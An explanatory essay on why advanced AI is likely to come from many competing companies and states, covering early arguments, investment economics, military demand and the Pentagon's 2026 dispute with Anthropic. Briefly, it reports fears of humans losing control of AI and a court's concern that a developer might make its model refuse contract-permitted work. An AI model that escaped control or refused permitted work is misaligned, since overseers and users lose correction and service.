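# Why advanced AI is likely to be developed by many competing actors

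## The argument and where it came from

Companies want artificial intelligence for profit, armed forces want it for military advantage, and scientists want it for new discoveries. Some people also want it because they expect it to bring about a far better world. No authority can make all of these parties stop or work together, so advanced AI will probably come out of many separate, competing projects. Each party decides only about its own project, so nobody decides how many projects there are or how fast and careful they are overall.

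People have made parts of this argument since at least the early 1990s. It matters to almost every plan for handling AI safely, because anyone who proposes to build AI slowly, or in one careful international project, has to explain what everybody else will be doing in the meantime.

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. This is close to what many researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes as performing at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Bostrom points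 out that this excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but they are not intellects, since nobody can, for example, have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

An actor is any party that can decide for itself to develop AI, such as a company, a government, an army, a university or an open-source group. A frontier developer is an actor whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. A concerted effort is development, or restraint, under a plan that binds all the actors able to build advanced AI. Because the plan must bind all of them, two companies that share their safety research do not qualify, nor does a country that regulates its own laboratories while others continue developing AI.

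### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a blunt early version of the argument in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years and argued that if it can happen, it will. Work would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

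Vinge goes straight from the size of the advantage to the failure of any ban. He does not say who would develop the technology despite a ban, or how they would evade it if every frightened government were enforcing it. He is more careful about whether machine minds are possible at all. He allows that they might not be, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued, or that brains might have so much more computing power than anyone supposed that hardware would level off far short of them.

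Vinge also argued that competition would favor more dangerous AI designs, because rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than a machine without them.

Bostrom's paper is mostly about how much computing power the brain uses and when computers will catch up. In one short section, "The demand for superintelligence", he considers whether people will choose to build superintelligence once they can, and answers yes "pretty confidently". He argues that each step toward it brings benefits. The computer industry will keep investing as long as there is competition and profit, and customers want what better machines can give them, such as better drugs, entertainment and relief from boring or dangerous jobs. He also notes, in a single sentence, that the military motive is strong. He sees no natural stopping point where opponents could plausibly say "this far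 and no further".

The section's best argument may be that AI development has no clear stopping point. To stop short of a dangerous level of AI, people would have to specify that level and stick to it, but each new system is only somewhat better than one they already use and like.

Bostrom expects the forces behind AI to overpower any resistance easily, but only up to human level. Around that level and beyond, he thinks strong political forces could conceivably oppose going further, because superintelligence might threaten the supremacy or even the survival of the human species. He expects development to continue if policymakers can be sure that AI is safe, and says it "might well continue anyway" if they cannot. This could happen because people do not mind machines gradually displacing biological humans, or because the forces driving development (short-term profit, curiosity, ideology and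 the desire for what superintelligence could do for its creators) are too strong for a collective ban. Governments might fail to agree on a ban, or might agree on one and then fail to carry it out.

Some people do not mind the prospect of machines displacing humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy found one author who held that human extinction would not matter if the machines kept only humanity's good sides, and another who thought it better for more intelligent machines to replace us. These two writers show that the attitude exists, but they are weak evidence that it influences events.

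Bostrom moves from "might well" to "probably" in his closing paragraph, where he writes that superior artificial intellects will "probably be created nevertheless", even without a guarantee of safety. He adds no argument between the two passages to justify the stronger word. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He was doubting whether and when it might happen, and he did not change the section on demand.

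### Joy and Kurzweil on giving technologies up

Writers on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) had imagined a similar contest before Vinge. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a book by the engineer Eric Drexler and two co-authors, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe races to catch up, and the United States starts behind but gains speed through its resources and software skill. Military interest follows on all sides, in both public and secret programs.

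In 2000, writers on this subject openly disagreed about whether anyone could call off such a race. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed with much of the diagnosis but rejected the conclusion. His *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000) expressed fear of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and suggested that robots as intelligent as people might be possible by 2030. Joy argued that governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, and that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He described the whole situation as "no plan, no control, no brakes", with no wartime enemy to blame for the pace, only "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need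 to know". He expected the danger to build up through small advances, each of them sensible, which is the same lack of a stopping point that Bostrom described, though Joy wanted to stop.

He still proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. These weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so an American program would have ended up arming rogue states and terrorists, and the country was safer without one.

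This is a good example of an actor with reason to stop whatever its rivals did, but it is less clear that AI is similar. A germ weapon is useful only to someone who wants to threaten or kill people, whereas AI earns its developers money at every step. Joy recognized the difficulty. He said that verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, was a difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem, and that it gets harder the more the forbidden work looks like legitimate work. He expected that technologies with widespread commercial uses would require scientists willing to blow the whistle and inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrecy.

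Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real but rejected abandoning whole fields, which he said would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations" in a competitive environment. He also saw no central project to shut down, because nanotechnology came out of a trend toward smaller parts in all of technology, and "myriad projects with diverse goals" were pursuing it. He argued that a broad ban would take treatments away from people with cancer, drive the research underground, and leave the least responsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

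These objections vary in strength. The one about economic suicide applies only to a nation that gives up alone. If all nations gave up together, none would fall behind another, though all would go without the benefits and be tempted to start again in secret. The warning about underground research depends on how easy the work is to hide. It is convincing for a pathogen that a college laboratory could make, but much less so for anything that needs a huge and conspicuous installation. Of these objections, the one about myriad projects carries over to AI most easily.

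The two men's views were closer than this suggests. Kurzweil said that they disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, and he favored a "fine-grained" kind. His examples included a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to replicate itself in a natural environment, and a design in which a replicating device has to get its instructions from a secure central server. He gave no such example for machine intelligence, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he came to think regulation and partial relinquishment might not be enough for AGI. It is hard to think of one, because a fine-grained ban needs a separable feature to forbid, and the feature of AI that frightens people is general ability, which is also what customers are paying for.

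### The argument in five premises

None of these authors set the argument out in steps. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. AI is valuable to several kinds of actor.
2. Many of these actors are able to build advanced AI, or will be.
3. Each of them has reason to go on whatever the others do.
4. Nothing binds them all.
5. Taking away any single motive would not stop the actors who have other motives.

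Therefore many actors develop advanced AI, and nobody chooses the result.

Vinge and Bostrom argued for a weaker claim, that somebody will build superintelligence. A single government project with no rivals would have proved them right. Getting from "somebody" to "many" requires premise 2, about who is able to build it, and neither of them counts how many could. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) does raise the question. It says one country might come to dominate AI but calls distributed development "perhaps more likely", whether in the open, as in academia, or in secret, as with weapons. It doesn't estimate the number of developers, but the argument needs only a handful of competitors.

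Anthropic's own reasoning is an example of premise 3, the reason to go on regardless. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can reason the same way, and each one that does gives the rest another sign that powerful AI is coming. Quartz remarks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a trap while helping to lead the gold rush. That is a fair reason to be wary of what Amodei says, but not to doubt the premise, which predicts that people will see the danger, say so and carry on. The formal models of racing address whether carrying on is the best response to rivals.

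Premise 4, that nothing binds all the actors, is the one Joy wanted to make false. It describes existing institutions, and people can build others. The second half of the conclusion also depends on this premise, because under a plan that bound everyone, somebody would have chosen the outcome, good or bad.

Premise 5 covers the case where one of the present motives for developing AI fades, for example because AI stops making money while armies and scientists still want it. The argument works without this premise for as long as the present motives last. The premise's weakness is that the motives may depend on each other. If commercial money pays for the computers and trains the people, armies and scientists could still want to continue after the profit ends but lack much of the means.

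The people who run each project make choices, and others can hold them responsible for those choices, but nobody chooses the combined result. That alone does not make the result bad, since nobody chooses the market price of bread either. The result is a coordination failure only if it is worse for all the parties than something they could have reached by acting together.

### Possible, likely or inevitable

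Writers state the conclusion with very different degrees of strength, sometimes within a single text. Few people would deny that many competing actors might build advanced AI, but the claim that they are bound to needs much more support. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the Singularity, his word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, was an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but added that people were free to set the initial conditions. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls the coming passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He argues against stopping on grounds close to Vinge's, saying that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped.

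The five premises do not show that development by many competing actors is inevitable. One of them is that no binding arrangement exists, but one may exist later. To claim inevitability, one must add that no such arrangement could ever come about, or rely on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) identifies this determinism in arguments that start with humanity "destined" to build AI as powerful as the human mind and end with an era of unimaginable powers and risks.

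In a talk twelve years after the paper, Vinge (2005) softened his claim, saying that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely of the futures that avoid catastrophe. He could see it failing to happen only if software never became good enough to use the hardware, or if there was a disaster. He did not include an agreement not to build it, and he still thought there were very good arguments that banning research is futile.

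The claim that many competing actors are likely to develop advanced AI is a forecast, and events could count against it. It would be wrong if the actors able to build advanced AI committed to a common plan and kept to it, or if only one of them remained. A single company or country dropping out would not be evidence against it, because the forecast is that the others would continue.

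## The economic motive

AI developers earn money long before anyone builds advanced AI, because they sell each model while working on the next. This gives investors a reason to fund every stage of development. By contrast, a fusion reactor that almost works has no customers, and a drug that fails its last trial earns nothing, so the backers of such projects wait years for one uncertain payoff.

### How each model helps pay for the next

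Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it raises productivity across the economy for many years, as electricity did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that such technologies spread widely, lead to many related inventions, and keep improving. They think AI appears to have all three characteristics. Wide use gives a developer customers in many industries, so a slump in one does not end its sales. Related inventions, such as coding assistants, give rise to companies that need better models but don't build their own. And because the models keep improving, existing customers have a reason to pay again.

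AI companies' sales can grow very fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Sales covered almost all of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses, and it had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its quarterly sales growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter.

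But sales fall far short of covering the planned expansion. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors supply part of the difference. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, had raised about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

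The big cloud companies spend far more than that. The combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion by 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) in *Financing the AI Buildout*. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the cash their operations bring in for the first time. He also projects $10.3 trillion of American data center investment over 2025–2032. At an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, that would be larger relative to the economy than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Much of the money goes to chipmakers. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

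All this spending is a bet that AI will do work that people now pay other people to do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests fairly directly whether it can. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

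A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can take over 41.3% of freelance work, because the client still has to find out which projects the agent got wrong, and for some kinds of work checking costs nearly as much as the job. But at 41.3% many clients could reasonably try the agent first and hire a person if it fails, whereas at 2.5% hardly anyone would use it. Bostrom expected something like this in 1998, when he wrote that the value of further improvements would seem to skyrocket as AI reached human level, and that funding would rise with it.

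### Why firms spend early

According to Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, many firms are investing heavily now because they hope to be in the first wave of companies whose AI products people adopt. This "race for first" is the usual explanation for why firms don't wait. A good market alone doesn't explain the hurry, because a cautious firm could let others make the expensive mistakes and enter once it knew what customers wanted.

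Being first matters most in a winner-takes-most market, where one firm gets most of the profits. Suppose five firms will share yearly profits of $100 billion. If they split the profits evenly, each gets $20 billion, and a firm that arrives a few months late loses only those months of its share. If the winner gets $80 billion and the others get $5 billion each, coming second costs a firm $75 billion a year. A firm facing that loss might sensibly build data centers before it has enough customers to fill them.

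There are two reasons to expect AI to be such a market. Training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so the firm with the most customers can spread its costs furthest. A developer whose models help build their successors might also turn a small lead into a large one. Anthropic seems to believe this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, describes such self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

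So far, no company has taken most of the market. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which may reflect price cuts by rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter, partly because people disliked several of its models. If customers leave that easily, no company's lead is secure. This makes an early win worth less than investors may hope, but a firm that slowed down would still start losing customers within months.

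### Costs that fall on other people

An investor can judge the odds perfectly and still fund a project that is bad for the world. In a hypothetical case, an investor puts $10 billion into an AI developer for a 5% chance of getting $500 billion back. The average return is $25 billion, a profit of $15 billion.

Suppose the same project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $10 trillion. That risk costs society $100 billion on average, but the investor doesn't count it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The project loses $85 billion on average when everyone is counted, but going ahead is still the right choice for the investor in purely financial terms.

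Externalities can also be benefits. Customers often gain much more from a product than they pay for it, and a cure for a disease helps people who have never heard of the company that developed it. If the project brought other people more than $85 billion in expected benefits, the world would be better off with it. The investor would make the same choice either way, so investment in AI is poor evidence that the world gains from it.

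This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1% chance of disaster. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million gets an expected cost of $10 million, which is trivial next to the gains, and nobody can settle which estimate is right by looking up how often advanced AI has gone wrong before. The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, but a company can pay only what it owns, so one worth $1.5 trillion could cover less than a sixth of a $10 trillion loss. However, if the disaster would also kill or ruin the investor, the investor has a selfish reason to avoid it.

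### Whether the returns are real

Investors may be too optimistic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the boom's effect so far. He finds that building data centers has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market gains that came with it.

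Furman's 0.3% is an estimate of the effect of the spending. It is small because he assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra investment, and imports add nothing to GDP. His simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, so the 0.3% does not show whether AI works. His judgment is that signs of a gain are visible "if you squint", but that they are "debatable and not large".

Other economists agree that the gains have been small. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in American productivity probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing quickly. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD is more pessimistic. He sees no "AI miracle" in the figures for 2024 and 2025 and says 2026 looks worse, according to an interview reported in Chinese by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has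 AI Really Raised Productivity?").

Small gains from AI now do not rule out large ones later. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, recalls that manufacturers had arranged their factories around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electricity allowed a better kind of factory, but only for owners willing to redesign the old one. Similarly, Furman says in the interview that 冯 reports that some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. He says most firms have hardly begun, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, which would be a big change for a rich country but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

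The size of the investment in AI shows only how confident investors are, so citing it as a reply to the skeptics is circular. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment productivity growth*, the economist Jessica Wachter works backward from the investment to the productivity boom that would justify it, though she grants that people could make mistakes.

Expected profits are enough to drive AI development. Companies hire researchers and buy chips because they expect to make money, and the resulting models exist whether or not the companies profit. Investors could be right that AI will be valuable and still lose money, if competition pushes prices down until customers get most of the benefit.

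The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. Croucher notes that Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data center loans.

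### What a crash would and would not stop

US stocks fell sharply twice in November 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% early in the month after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. In the week Anthropic's shares began trading, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher thinks the Nasdaq's fall reflected investors' concern about how companies pay for AI, rather than about whether AI works.

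Companies are paying for more and more of this construction with debt. Croucher reports that the ECB found free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for its investments, turned negative in 2026 for most of the giant American cloud companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the bank also counts more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that do not appear on big technology companies' balance sheets. If lenders became unwilling to lend, much of the planned construction would stop.

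In a crash, the companies that depend most on outside money would fail first. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, found that the heaviest losses in the early November sell-off were among specialized firms that rent out computing power for AI. The largest of them, CoreWeave, fell 15.4% in a week and was down 56.6% over the year, while Alphabet ended the same week 2.1% higher. A longer crash would probably leave fewer developers, and the survivors would be those with profitable businesses outside AI.

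If AI companies went bankrupt, what they had already built would remain. Many of the builders in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s went bankrupt, but, as Croucher points out, demand eventually caught up and their networks were used. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI, because unused chips lose their value much faster than unused cable. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus, and he lists obsolescence among the risks to investors. However, the trained models and published research would survive, and a bankrupt company's engineers could take what they know to a new employer.

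AI research has been through a long shortage of money before. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who says that generous defense funding gave researchers $10 million computers in the 1960s, while by the early 1980s they were using $100,000 machines. Computers became cheaper over those years, but budgets shrank about as fast, so the computing power available to researchers barely rose and progress nearly stopped. This is good evidence that a funding collapse can delay AI by many years, but also evidence that the delay ends, because researchers resumed the work once cheap computers were powerful enough. If funding collapsed today, researchers would also have models that already sell to restart from.

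If a halt ended the building boom and erased the stock gains, the model that Furman uses implies that American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, with "nothing resembling a recession". He cautions that this is just one model, but the estimate weakens the argument that the economy already depends too heavily on AI to slow down. It does not apply to Kurzweil's warning about "economic suicide", which concerned a country that stops while others continue.

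### Companies with other goals

Profit might matter less if the people running an AI company were free to ignore it. Anthropic is a good test because it designed its ownership partly to give them that freedom. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to go public in October, describes a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

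Two special shares keep control of Anthropic from public shareholders, and neither entitles its holder to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' control ends once the number of founders in their company has been below three for 90 days.

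Anthropic's shareholders cannot vote out its leaders for earning too little, so shareholder votes do not force the company to chase profit. But the structure only permits restraint and does not require it, because whoever is in charge decides how to balance the several interests they have a duty to consider. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule Anthropic's trust if the employees join them, and describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The agreement that governs the trust was not public shortly before the filing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

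The founders also keep a financial interest. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Even after this unusually large pledge, each founder would have about $4 billion left.

Anthropic's bills probably limit its freedom more than its shareholders do. It has $895.4 billion of spending commitments, so it needs its revenue to keep growing, whatever its trustees believe about safety, and that growth depends on having models that customers prefer to those of its competitors. Some of Anthropic's leaders have called for slower development across the industry, but Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. If it did, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic's trust and founders' share have no power over those companies.

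## The military motive and rivalry between states

Armed forces would want AI even if nobody made money from it and a crash drove investors away, because they care most about how they compare with their rivals. Governments can also do things that ordinary customers cannot, such as forcing a company to supply them.

### What armed forces want from AI

Much of what militaries and intelligence services want from AI is help with office work. Intelligence services collect far more messages, images and documents than their analysts can read, and a model can search and translate them. Planners want to compare ways of moving troops and supplies, and maintenance crews want to know which engine will fail next. In cyber operations, a model can look for software flaws to fix or exploit. The most controversial use is in autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each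 attack.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to a federal court ruling in a dispute between the company and the Pentagon (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The rules had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

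The military uses a tailored version of Claude, the model that Anthropic sells to businesses. This overlap between civilian and military uses makes AI harder to limit than a weapon. Civilians have no need for biological weapons, but a model that can summarize insurance claims can also summarize intercepted phone calls. To keep the model out of military use, inspectors would have to check what people do with it, and even its developer may be unable to do that. The court found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and that the company's limits on military use were purely contractual.

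Governments could still ban a single application, such as autonomous weapons. Such a ban might save many lives but would hardly reduce the number of actors developing advanced AI. Companies could keep building better models for other purposes, and armies could use those models for anything the ban did not cover.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account. Suppose country A fears cyberattacks and buys AI to protect its networks. Country B sees A's new data centers but cannot tell what they are for. Even if B trusts A's present government, the next one might be hostile, and no world authority would rescue B if it guessed wrong. So B builds data centers too. A knows it means no harm, so it takes B's response as a sign of hostility and builds more.

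This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis called the resulting escalation the "spiral model". Charles Glaser stresses in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this escalation can happen between states that seek only security.

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fortress is easy to recognize as defensive because it cannot move. Tanks can repel an invasion or carry one out. The two variables give four cases:

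| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell them apart** | The most dangerous case. A state has to threaten its neighbors to feel safe, and may want to strike first. | States still frighten each other, but each can often protect itself without leaving the others exposed. |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can recognize an aggressor and may get some warning, but attacking is still tempting. | The safest case. Peaceful states buy defenses, which threaten nobody. |

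Other states will find it very hard to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model to defend software against attack, while its rules let military customers use Claude for offensive operations. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They warn that two states could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

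It is less clear whether AI favors attack. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could help people invent biological weapons, or help a state find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. But they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. In cyber operations, a model that finds a flaw also lets the defender fix it, but the defender has to repair every machine, while the attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. The balance probably differs between kinds of warfare and will shift over time. A cautious military planner who cannot tell whether AI favors attack or defense will probably prepare for the worst case.

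### The fear of a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the leader could impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. For AI to give a state such an advantage, it would have to improve itself fast enough to extend a lead of a few months to many years. The state would then have to turn the resulting superintelligence into military power, perhaps by locating all of a rival's submarines or building an impenetrable missile defense.

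Any of these steps could fail. Spies might steal the leader's methods before the lead mattered, and even brilliant weapon designs have to be manufactured.

The possibility of a decisive advantage still makes coming second more dangerous. Jervis argued that states are less likely to cooperate when being exploited would harm them badly. In an ordinary arms race, the state in second place is somewhat weaker and can try to catch up. If a decisive advantage is possible, it may never get the chance. A government that thought such an advantage only 10% likely might still hurry. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

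Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could also push the state that is behind to attack first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they think either might risk one if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, since a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there.

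They expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely. If they are right, governments today are buying AI mostly for its ordinary uses, and little of the buying is driven by fear of a decisive advantage.

### What governments are buying

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, only slightly more than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

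These contracts are too small to fund frontier AI development. The American military mostly buys what investors and commercial customers have already paid for. If that funding stopped, the military would have to spend vastly more to keep development going, and it might be willing to. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

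The Pentagon also wants fewer limits on the AI it buys. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The military had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports this request, based on records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

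China's government has published its ambitions too. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and called for AI to support military command, war games and equipment. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about civilian use, with a target of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, logistics and electronic warfare. The paper estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, and public contract notices leave out secret work.

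Smaller powers are also buying military AI. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Britain can build such a system without training a frontier model of its own, so the number of states that want military AI is weak evidence of how many will develop advanced AI.

### When one supplier refuses

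In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them, but in 2026 it refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing laws had not been written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

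On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

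Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. By the end of August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the military's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

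Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite results. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

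The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

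The Pentagon's supporters reasonably worry about relying on a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that such a supplier creates a risk in wartime even if it intends no sabotage. The California court found that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, which addresses part of this worry. Anthropic could still build the next model differently, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

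The military still had access to AI after Anthropic's refusal because the company's competitors were ready to supply it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could afford the loss better than most companies because its sales were growing fast.

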